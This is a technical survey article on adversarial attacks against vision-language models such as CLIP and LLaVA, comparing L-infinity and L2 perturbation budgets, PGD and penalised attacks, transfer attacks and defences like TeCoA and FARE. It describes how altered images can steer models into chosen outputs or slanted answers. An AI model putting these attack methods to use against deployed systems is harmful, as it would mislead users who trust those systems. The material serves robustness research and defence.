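# Attacks on vision-language models beyond L-infinity image noise: L2 budgets, altered text and joint attacks

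## Threat models, vision-language models and the usual L-infinity test

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. Some of these models score how well a picture fits a description. Others take a picture and a question and write an answer. Like earlier image-recognition networks, they can make mistakes when an attacker alters an input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and they call a model robust if it still answers them correctly. How robust a model is depends on what the attacker may do. Most studies of vision-language models assume that the attacker may change every pixel value of the image by up to a tiny fixed amount but leaves the text alone.

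### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the model, and what the attack is meant to achieve. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog runs along the beach". The attacker might alter the photograph, the caption or both. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) represents the altered input as the original plus a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each kind of input, under the constraint $\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$. A perturbation to the photograph adds small numbers to the pixel values, while one to the caption replaces characters or words.

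The limit $\epsilon_i$ is the budget, and the norm $p$ determines how the change is measured. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one number, so under a budget of 4/255 the attacker can change every number by up to 4 levels. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a text budget might allow one edited character.

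A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel value. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and must either query the model repeatedly or use a transfer attack, which is prepared on a different model in the hope that it will also work on the target. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system. Usage varies a little. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applies "black-box" to an attacker who has the weights but does not know how the user preprocesses the image.

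An untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog succeeds if the model answers anything other than "dog", while a targeted attack must make the model give an answer the attacker chose. For example, in *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model caption ordinary photographs with "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing."

Two measures of the outcome are common. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack reaches its goal, and papers differ on which inputs they count. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 40 after it. Its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is 50% if only the 80 images it first classified correctly are counted, and 60% if all 100 are counted, including the 20 it already got wrong. A stronger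 attack within the same budget can lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it, so a figure from a weak attack may overstate the model's robustness.

### How CLIP and generative models read an image

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, in a shared space. Training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

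This is enough to classify images without any training on the classes in question, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and embeds each prompt $t_k$ with the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose prompt lies closest in angle to the image:

$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)).$$

Since the prompts stay fixed, an attacker who alters the image only has to turn $\phi(x)$ until it is closer to a wrong prompt than to the correct one. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP at only 2/255, its average accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

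A generative VLM uses the same image encoder to generate text about a picture. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, CLIP's encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small projection network converts these into the form in which the language model, Vicuna, receives words. Vicuna then processes them together with the user's question and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training first updated the projection network alone, then updated it together with Vicuna, and left CLIP's encoder unchanged throughout. OpenFlamingo connects the same encoder to another language model, MPT, through cross-attention layers, which let MPT use the image vectors as it generates text.

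An attack on one vision-language model can also work on another that uses the same image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prepared adversarial images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and tested them on LLaVA. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Good captions of the COCO photographs score around 100 or more. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. Images prepared against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker who knows the encoder therefore needs no access to the language model that writes the answer.

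### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to find such perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a classifier this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a generative VLM it is the same quantity summed over the tokens of the correct answer. PGD then repeats one update:

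$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct answer, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations.

Under a budget of 4/255, an attack can move a pixel value of 120 anywhere from 116 to 124. It starts from a random point in that range, say 118, and moves in steps of 1/255. If the gradient shows that raising the value would raise the loss, the attack moves it to 119. At the same time, it moves every other value in the image one level in whichever direction raises the loss. It then recomputes the gradient on the new image and steps again. Once the value reaches 124, a further upward step would take it to 125, so the projection $\Pi$ clips it back to 124. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. This does not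 weaken the attack under an L-infinity budget, because a large change to one pixel value does not reduce how much the others can change.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how far it falls short by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Later work mostly uses Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size, or AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes APGD.

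The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, each training step attacks the current batch of images with PGD (the inner maximum), then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. The formula covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ is an L-infinity ball around the image, any protection the model gains against larger changes to fewer pixels, or against an edited caption, is a by-product.

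### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as ordinary training, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The first defences for CLIP therefore briefly fine-tuned the trained model's image encoder on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) applies the min-max recipe to CLIP's own zero-shot classifier. With $z$ for the attacked image and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the prompts of the ImageNet classes, its loss is

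$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

Lowering this loss moves the embedding of an attacked dog image towards "a photo of a dog" and away from the other 999 prompts. The original version used two PGD steps at 1/255 and trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Schlarmann and colleagues found that ten steps and two epochs work better, raising a small CLIP encoder's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%. Later comparisons such as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) use the revised settings, so "TeCoA" in a recent table usually means the stronger version.

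Schlarmann and colleagues objected that the loss trains the encoder against one fixed list of class names, which may distort the embedding for anything not on that list. They also objected that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so training can stretch or shrink embeddings. Changes in length would not affect a zero-shot classifier, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embedding with its length intact.

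Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and requires the new encoder to give an attacked image $x+\delta$ the embedding that the old one gave the clean image $x$:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\delta\,:\,\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2.$$

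The L2 norm in this formula measures how far the embedding moves. The attacker's budget on the pixels is still L-infinity.

The clean image is itself among the permitted inputs, as the case $\delta=0$, so a small loss also means that the new encoder treats clean images almost as the old one did. That is why a FARE encoder can go straight into a finished LLaVA: the projection network and the language model receive nearly the vectors on which their developers trained them. Zero-shot classification survives for a similar reason. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

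$$\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\ \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. How well the constraint holds can be measured. On clean ImageNet images the average squared distance from the original embedding was 47.6 for the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and 292.7 for its TeCoA counterpart.

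Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods at 2/255 and at 4/255, and a superscript 2 or 4 marks the training budget. Their evaluation became the standard test. For classification, they ran two forms of APGD for 100 steps each on 1,000 images per dataset. For LLaVA, they attacked 500 images per task in stages, starting with attacks that needed little compute and then using more precise ones on the images where those failed. All the attacks were white-box.

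| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | LLaVA captions (CIDEr), clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

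The accuracies are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the captions are for COCO. At 4/255 the two methods classify almost equally well, but FARE has about seven points more clean accuracy and produces better captions with or without an attack. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, TeCoA⁴ leads at 4/255 by 44.3% to 33.3%. It also leads by 31.7% to 30.5% when LLaVA answers questions from the VQAv2 benchmark.

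Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and 10,000 APGD steps at 4/255. Every attempt succeeded with the original CLIP encoder, but none succeeded with TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴.

These success rates can make a bad model look good, though. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment at 16/255 with ten images per sentence, and the attack succeeded on 65.0% of inputs with FARE⁴ but on only 26.7% with TeCoA⁴. Yet under the weaker 4/255 attack, which failed against both encoders, the TeCoA⁴ captions scored 65.2 and the FARE⁴ captions 80.4. They hypothesize that LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder tends to write without much regard to the image, which makes it hard to steer by altering the image.

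### The strongest L-infinity results of 2025 and 2026

Many later papers keep TeCoA's short fine-tuning on ImageNet and refine the loss. In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues align groups of augmented images and reworded prompts instead of single ones, as TeCoA does. Their method, AoS, reached 42.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 15 datasets, compared with 37.6% for TeCoA and 37.2% for FARE. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) raised the average to 43.9%. These gains are steady but small, and they were measured on a small encoder with a small budget. When Dong and colleagues tested AoS at 4/255 without retraining it, robust accuracy was 9.5%. Retraining at 4/255 raised it to 18.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.7% to 38.5%. TeCoA and FARE remain the usual baselines. *Textual Response-Aware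 Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) compares its method with both and with five others.

The large improvements came from replacing brief fine-tuning with adversarial training from the start. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model, ΔCLIP, this way on more than five billion image-text samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At 4/255, it classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, against 42.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 35.4% for FARE⁴ in the same test. On a dataset of car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE⁴ 12.7%, which supports their suspicion that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 5.0% and FARE⁴ 11.1%. ΔCLIP is also a larger encoder that reads larger images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

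Wang and colleagues then built a LLaVA model around ΔCLIP and trained that model adversarially too. Their most robust version scored 81.3 on COCO captions at 8/255, twice the largest budget in the FARE evaluation, where LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 30.4.

Malik and colleagues provide a fairer comparison on size. They took encoders from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which were trained adversarially on web data, and trained LLaVA's other parts around them in the usual way. One of these encoders is as large as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. Under staged attacks at 8/255, captions averaged 41.6 over two datasets with this encoder and 13.0 with FARE⁴. A larger encoder did better still, scoring 57.2 on COCO alone. That is below Wang and colleagues' 81.3, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the test images differ, as do the FARE⁴ baselines (17.9 and 30.4).

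Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower ceiling to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP's original embedding. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because their best encoders not only lacked the constraint but also trained on vastly more data. An unconstrained encoder trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE⁴, though it was also smaller. Both groups found that adversarial training of LLaVA fails if it starts with the ordinary CLIP encoder rather than a robust one. Wang and colleagues report a "completely crashed model", and Malik and colleagues saw the average clean caption score fall from 100.3 to 54.8 with no gain in robustness.

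All of these scores depend heavily on the attack. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 48.6 on COCO at 8/255 under a single APGD run and 17.9 under the staged attacks. The same change of attack, again at 8/255, lowered the score for their own larger encoder from 87.8 to 57.2. A difference of a few points between papers that used different attacks therefore means very little.

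### Why L-infinity became the default, and what it leaves out

Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of perturbations that captures what looks alike to people, and they used the L-infinity ball because earlier work had studied it as a natural choice. They left "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" to later research. The L-infinity ball is also convenient because the best step is the sign of the gradient, projection only requires clipping each value, and a single number such as 4/255 describes the whole threat. The perceptual argument holds up reasonably well for small budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues judged perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible and those at 4/255 noticeable to a user who pays close attention.

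After that, the convention lasted because it kept results comparable. Schlarmann and colleagues could have trained FARE on any collection of images, but they chose ImageNet to stay comparable with TeCoA. Later authors have had the same reason to keep the budgets.

There are separate reasons for leaving the text unaltered. Schlarmann and colleagues were worried about a third party spreading manipulated images on the web while an honest user types the question. Dong and colleagues note that a zero-shot classifier's class prompts can be stored inside the system, where an attacker cannot access them. Both arguments are sound for those uses, but they don't apply when the attacker supplies the text. That attacker could be a seller uploading a product photograph with its description, or a user trying to get around a model's rules.

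The L-infinity ball is also an odd match for the changes people fail to notice. It allows a small change to all 150,528 values of a photograph but excludes a change of 30 levels to a single pixel, which an L2 budget might easily allow. It cannot describe changing "dog" to "dig" in a caption, or an attack that changes the picture less because it also changes the caption.

Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and 7 use only non-visual inputs. Schlarmann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say they did not address text attacks. TeCoA, FARE, AoS and ΔCLIP all apply adversarial training only to the image encoder, so their text encoders have not been trained to resist altered captions.

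## Image perturbations with an L2 budget

An L2 budget limits the total size of a perturbation and lets the attacker decide how to distribute it. In the photograph of a dog on a beach, an attacker who leaves the sky untouched can change the dog more, whereas an L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately. The two budgets therefore permit different sets of altered images and call for different attacks.

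### The L2 ball and the L-infinity ball

Let the image $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers and $\delta$ the list of changes to them. The two norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L2 ball of radius $r$ around an image $x$ contains every image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le r$, and the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. If an image consisted of only two numbers, the L2 ball would be a disc and the L-infinity ball a square. The square's corners, where both numbers have changed by $\epsilon$, are its farthest points from the centre. A real image has many more numbers, so the corners of its L-infinity ball are much farther from the centre.

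Each ball fits inside a large enough ball of the other kind. In the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$, no change exceeds $\epsilon$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2\le d\,\epsilon^2.$$

The L-infinity ball therefore lies inside the L2 ball of radius $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. In the other direction, one squared change cannot exceed the sum of all of them. For any $i$ in the L2 ball of radius $r$,

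$$\delta_i^2\le\sum_{j=1}^{d}\delta_j^2\le r^2,$$

so that ball lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius $r$. Smaller radii would not do. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ gives an L2 norm of exactly $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, and changing a single value by $r$ gives an L-infinity norm of exactly $r$. Whenever $r$ is larger than $\epsilon$ but smaller than $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, each ball contains images that the other excludes.

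### A worked example at 224 by 224 pixels

Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 before computing a norm, which is why L-infinity budgets are written as fractions with denominator 255. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) follows this convention for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many CLIP encoders. Such an image has $d=150{,}528$ pixel values, and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. On the 0 to 255 scale, every norm is 255 times larger, so an L2 budget of 3 becomes 765.

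An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 3 evenly over the image can change each value by $3/388\approx0.0077$, or about 2/255. If the attacker concentrates the budget on one square of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 768 values, each value can change by $3/\sqrt{768}\approx0.108$, or about 28/255. At the extreme, the budget is just enough to turn three black pixels white, because this changes nine values by 1 each and the square root of 9 is 3.

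The usual L-infinity budget is 4/255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of $388\times4/255\approx6.1$, about twice the L2 budget. The altered square, at 28/255, has seven times the change that the L-infinity budget allows. So neither set of permitted images contains the other. An L2 ball would need a radius of at least 6.1 to contain the L-infinity ball, and a radius of at most 4/255, about 0.016, to fit inside it.

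Robustness to L-infinity attacks therefore guarantees very little protection against L2 attacks. A model that withstands every L-infinity perturbation within 4/255 is sure to withstand L2 perturbations only up to a norm of 0.016. But the perturbations allowed by the two budgets overlap a good deal. With an L2 budget of 3, an attacker can still change about a quarter of the values by 4/255 each, and training on L-infinity attacks exposes a model to perturbations of that kind.

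All these figures depend on the size of the image, because $\sqrt{d}$ grows in proportion to its side length. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 3 spread evenly comes to about 14/255 per value, compared with 1/255 at 448 by 448 pixels. An L2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the resolution, whereas an L-infinity budget sets the same limit on each value at any image size.

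The effect of image size on the L2 norm matters in practice for generative VLMs, because they take images of different sizes. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) prepared perturbations at 224 by 224 pixels, then enlarged them by interpolation to 364 by 364 for BLIP2 and 448 by 448 for MiniGPT4-v2. Doubling a perturbation's height and width replaces each value with about four similar ones, so its L2 norm roughly doubles while its L-infinity norm stays about the same.

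### PGD under an L2 budget

PGD needs two changes to work under an L2 budget, one to the step and one to the projection. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient. When the limit is on the L2 length of the step, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best step points along the gradient itself and not just along its signs:

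$$\delta'=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Suppose two values have gradients of 0.03 and 0.04, which together have an L2 length of 0.05. With $\alpha=0.1$, the L2 step changes the values by 0.06 and 0.08, whereas the sign step changes both by 0.1. The L2 attack thus makes larger changes where they raise the loss more. Dividing by $\|g\|_2$ keeps the step's length at $\alpha$ even when the model is so confident that the gradient is close to zero.

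If the new perturbation is too large, the projection shrinks all of it by the same factor, and a final clip keeps the pixel values valid:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(x+\delta'\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{r}{\|\delta'\|_2}\right)\right).$$

If the L2 budget is 3 and a perturbation has norm 3.3, the projection multiplies every change by $3/3.3\approx0.91$. This weakens the perturbation but preserves its pattern, whereas clipping each value separately under an L-infinity budget can change the pattern.

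The final clip cannot push the image out of the L2 ball, because the original values lie between 0 and 1 and clipping can only move an altered value back towards its original. But clipping can leave some of the budget unused. If the attack adds 28/255 to a value of 250/255, clipping reduces the change to 5/255, and the attack needs further steps to use the remainder elsewhere.

Rounding also removes part of an L2 perturbation when the attacker saves the image. Image files normally store 256 levels per value, so any change of less than half a level disappears. A perturbation spread evenly over a 224-pixel image is lost entirely if its L2 norm is below about 0.76. Larger perturbations also contain many tiny changes, because an L2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found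 that several studies test attacks on unrounded numbers, and they recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing.

### Attacks that penalise the norm

An attacker can also put a price on the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a limit. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made this approach well known with an attack on image classifiers in 2017. Huang and colleagues use a version of it against CLIP:

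$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\big]+c\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attack loss, which falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. In Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack, it is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and the original. The formula averages over many images $x$ because they want a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that they can add unchanged to any image. Carlini and Wagner attacked one image at a time. They squared the norm, put the weight on the attack loss instead, and adjusted that weight for each image to try to find the smallest successful perturbation.

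The weight $c$ sets the trade-off between the perturbation's L2 norm and the average similarity. With $c=0.02$, increasing the norm by one unit improves the objective only if it lowers the average similarity by more than 0.02. The perturbation's final size depends on the encoders, the images and the optimiser, so Huang and colleagues describe it as not bounded.

The paper's weights still give a rough upper limit on the L2 norm. With no perturbation, the similarity is 1 and the penalty is 0, so a perturbation that lowers the average similarity to 0 is an improvement if $c\|\delta\|_2 < 1$, meaning its norm is below $1/c$. For the three weights used, 0.025, 0.02 and 0.015, the limits are 40, 50 and 67. These are not measured norms, but they are far above 18.3, the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 12/255, the paper's L-infinity budget.

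Huang and colleagues prepared perturbations on sets of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine others. They defined attack success as the share of clean accuracy that the perturbation destroys. Averaged over eight classification datasets, their L-infinity attack reached 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6% with the three sets, and their penalised L2 attack reached 74.0%, 82.9% and 89.7%. The L2 attack did better and improved faster as the sets grew, but the comparison is complicated because they also lowered the weight on the L2 penalty for each larger set. Some of its improvement may therefore come from larger perturbations and not from the additional encoders.

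A bounded attack fixes the size of the perturbation and is judged by how often it succeeds. A penalised attack lets the size vary, and Carlini and Wagner's version aims to succeed on every image and is judged by how large the perturbation had to be. Suppose such an attack fools a model on all 100 test images, but with a norm of at most 3 on only 90 of them. Its success rate is 100%, but it shows only that an attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can fool the model on at least 90 images. The average norm would not reveal this, so readers need the norm for each image, or at least the share of images within a stated limit.

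For a universal perturbation, a single norm is enough because every image receives the same perturbation. The penalty weight can't replace the norm, since its effect depends on the attack loss and the image resolution. A weight of 0.02 has a different effect when the loss is a cosine similarity, which can fall by at most 2, than when it is a cross-entropy, which has no such limit. Doubling an image's height and width also doubles the norm, and therefore the penalty, for noise of the same strength per value.

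Shrinking a penalised perturbation to the desired norm allows a rough comparison, but it probably understates what a bounded attack could do, because the pattern was optimised for a larger norm.

### L2 budgets in work on CLIP and generative models

Vision-language models have no standard L2 budget comparable to the L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The smallest L2 budget discussed here is the 3 in the worked example. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used it alongside an L-infinity budget of 4/255 in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They had CLIP encoders judge which of two images is more like a reference image, and attacked the reference with 100 steps of APGD. On NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgements, four ordinary CLIP encoders matched the human judgement on 82% to 87% of the clean examples, but on at most 0.1% under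 either attack.

Croce and colleagues included the L2 attack to represent threats absent from a defence's training. A full-budget L-infinity perturbation has twice the L2 norm that the L2 attack allows, so an encoder that does better under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack is not necessarily robust to L2 perturbations in general.

Transfer attacks use much larger budgets. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) prepares universal perturbations on CLIP and uses them against other image models, with an L2 budget of 20. Spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, that changes each color value by about 13/255. Large budgets are also usual under the L-infinity norm. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues describes 16/255 as common practice for transfer attacks on image classifiers.

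For generative models, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) directly compares several budgets. The attack alters an image so that a model answers questions about it correctly but with a slant, as if the user had also typed an instruction such as "talk positive". The table gives the percentage of MiniGPT-4's answers that had the desired sentiment. The second column shows the largest L2 norm each budget permits on a 224-pixel image.

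| Budget | Largest L2 norm | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 8 | 16 | 66 |
| L2, 6 | 6 | 25 | 20 | 76 |
| L2, 12 | 12 | 40 | 20 | 78 |
| L2, 24 | 24 | 83 | 35 | 72 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 24.3 | 26 | 27 | 54 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 48.7 | 44 | 33 | 70 |
| Typed instruction, no attack | 0 | 61 | 16 | 78 |

The L2 budget of 24 and the L-infinity budget of 16/255 allow nearly the same total change. The L2 ball contains almost all of the L-infinity ball, so an L2 attacker can use nearly every perturbation available to an L-infinity attacker, and many more. For positive answers, the L2 attack reached 83% and the L-infinity attack 26%. The L2 attack also did better than the L-infinity attack at 32/255, which allows twice the total change, and better than typing the instruction.

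The differences for neutral and negative answers are small or irregular. The paper's experiments use only 15 photographs, and the share of positive answers without an attack is 8% in this experiment but 18% in the main results. The figures support the claim that being free to concentrate the changes can help an attacker a great deal, but they are too few to show how much it helps in general.

### What people notice

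Researchers choose small budgets so that people will overlook the perturbations, but they have seldom checked whether a norm measures what people notice. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 of which used p-norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest offered no justification.

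Sen and colleagues then measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Each participant saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the change was just noticeable. The ten kinds of perturbation ranged from a single altered value to PGD noise over the whole image. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had data from 42 participants. If the L2 norm measured visibility, all ten kinds would become noticeable at the same L2 norm.

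The L2 norm at which participants noticed a change depended on the type of perturbation and its location. On the macaw image, the median participant noticed PGD noise at an L2 norm of 4.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. When the perturbation instead moved every value by the same amount towards the middle of the scale, the median was 17.3. On the cat image, Sen and colleagues altered the red channel of 288 pixels. The changes became noticeable at 62 levels out of 255 when the pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 levels when they were around the eyes. The corresponding L2 norms are 4.1 and 2.5.

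The comparison on the cat is evidence against every norm in this family, including L-infinity, because both perturbations changed the same number of values and differed only in where those values were. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, came closest to a constant threshold, but its threshold still varied considerably.

The macaw result gives a rough idea of how visible a budget of 3 is. Noise with a norm of 4.1 on a 299-pixel image amounts to about 2/255 per value, and noise of that strength on a 224-pixel image has a norm of about 3.1. The median participant could just see such noise, at least on this photograph, although Schlarmann and colleagues judged 2/255 imperceptible. But the conditions favoured detection, because participants watched the image change and could return to the original, while a person who comes across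 an altered photograph online has nothing to compare it with.

By the same estimate, an L2 budget of 6 is about twice the amount of PGD noise that the median participant could just notice. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* nevertheless presents it as less noticeable than an L-infinity budget of 16/255, citing a 2018 experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter. That experiment used thumbnails from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and, as Sen and colleagues point out, tested whether people still put them in the same category, not whether they noticed a change. The comparison between the two budgets also depends on image size. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, a full perturbation of 16/255 has an L2 norm of only 3.5, so a budget of 6 is larger. On a 224-pixel photograph, a budget of 6 is about a quarter of the L2 norm of the full L-infinity perturbation, so it could plausibly be less noticeable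 if the attack spreads its changes widely.

A small L2 norm is a less reliable sign that a change is hard to see when the attack concentrates the change in one area. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compares adversarial images with equal L2 norms and finds that changes confined to a patch tend to be easier to see, so it proposes a corrected index. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a photograph slightly is hardly visible but changes so many pixel values that the norm is large.

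A recent test with images made to attack generative VLMs suggests that people miss many larger perturbations when they cannot see the original. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and told them to look for perturbations. Participants identified 42% of the altered images at an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At 224 × 224 pixels, these budgets allow L2 norms of up to 24.3 and 12.2, so the images may have changed far more in total than an L2 budget of 3 allows.

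In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, AnyAttack, but only about 30% of those from another, M-Attack. All 40 images were altered, and because everyone had to choose half of them, the rates average 50% by design. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks by visibility, but not to estimate how often a person would notice each one. The ranking still shows that attacks with the same budget can differ widely in how visible they are.

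## How encoders trained against L-infinity attacks fare against L2 attacks and patches

FARE and TeCoA train CLIP's image encoder on L-infinity perturbations only. Two studies from 2025 tested the encoders against L2 perturbations and reached different conclusions. Huang and colleagues added universal perturbations from their X-Transfer attack to ordinary photographs and concluded that both encoders remain vulnerable to L2 noise and to adversarial patches. Croce and colleagues used the encoders to judge which images look alike and found them robust to both L-infinity and L2 perturbations. The results differ less than the conclusions do, and the studies used different tasks, different training budgets and perturbations of very different sizes.

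### How X-Transfer makes one perturbation for many encoders

X-Transfer is a transfer attack that optimises the perturbation on surrogates, which are other publicly available CLIP encoders. A perturbation that fools many different surrogates is more likely to fool an encoder that was not among them. But each extra surrogate adds computation, because an ordinary ensemble attack computes a gradient through every surrogate at every step.

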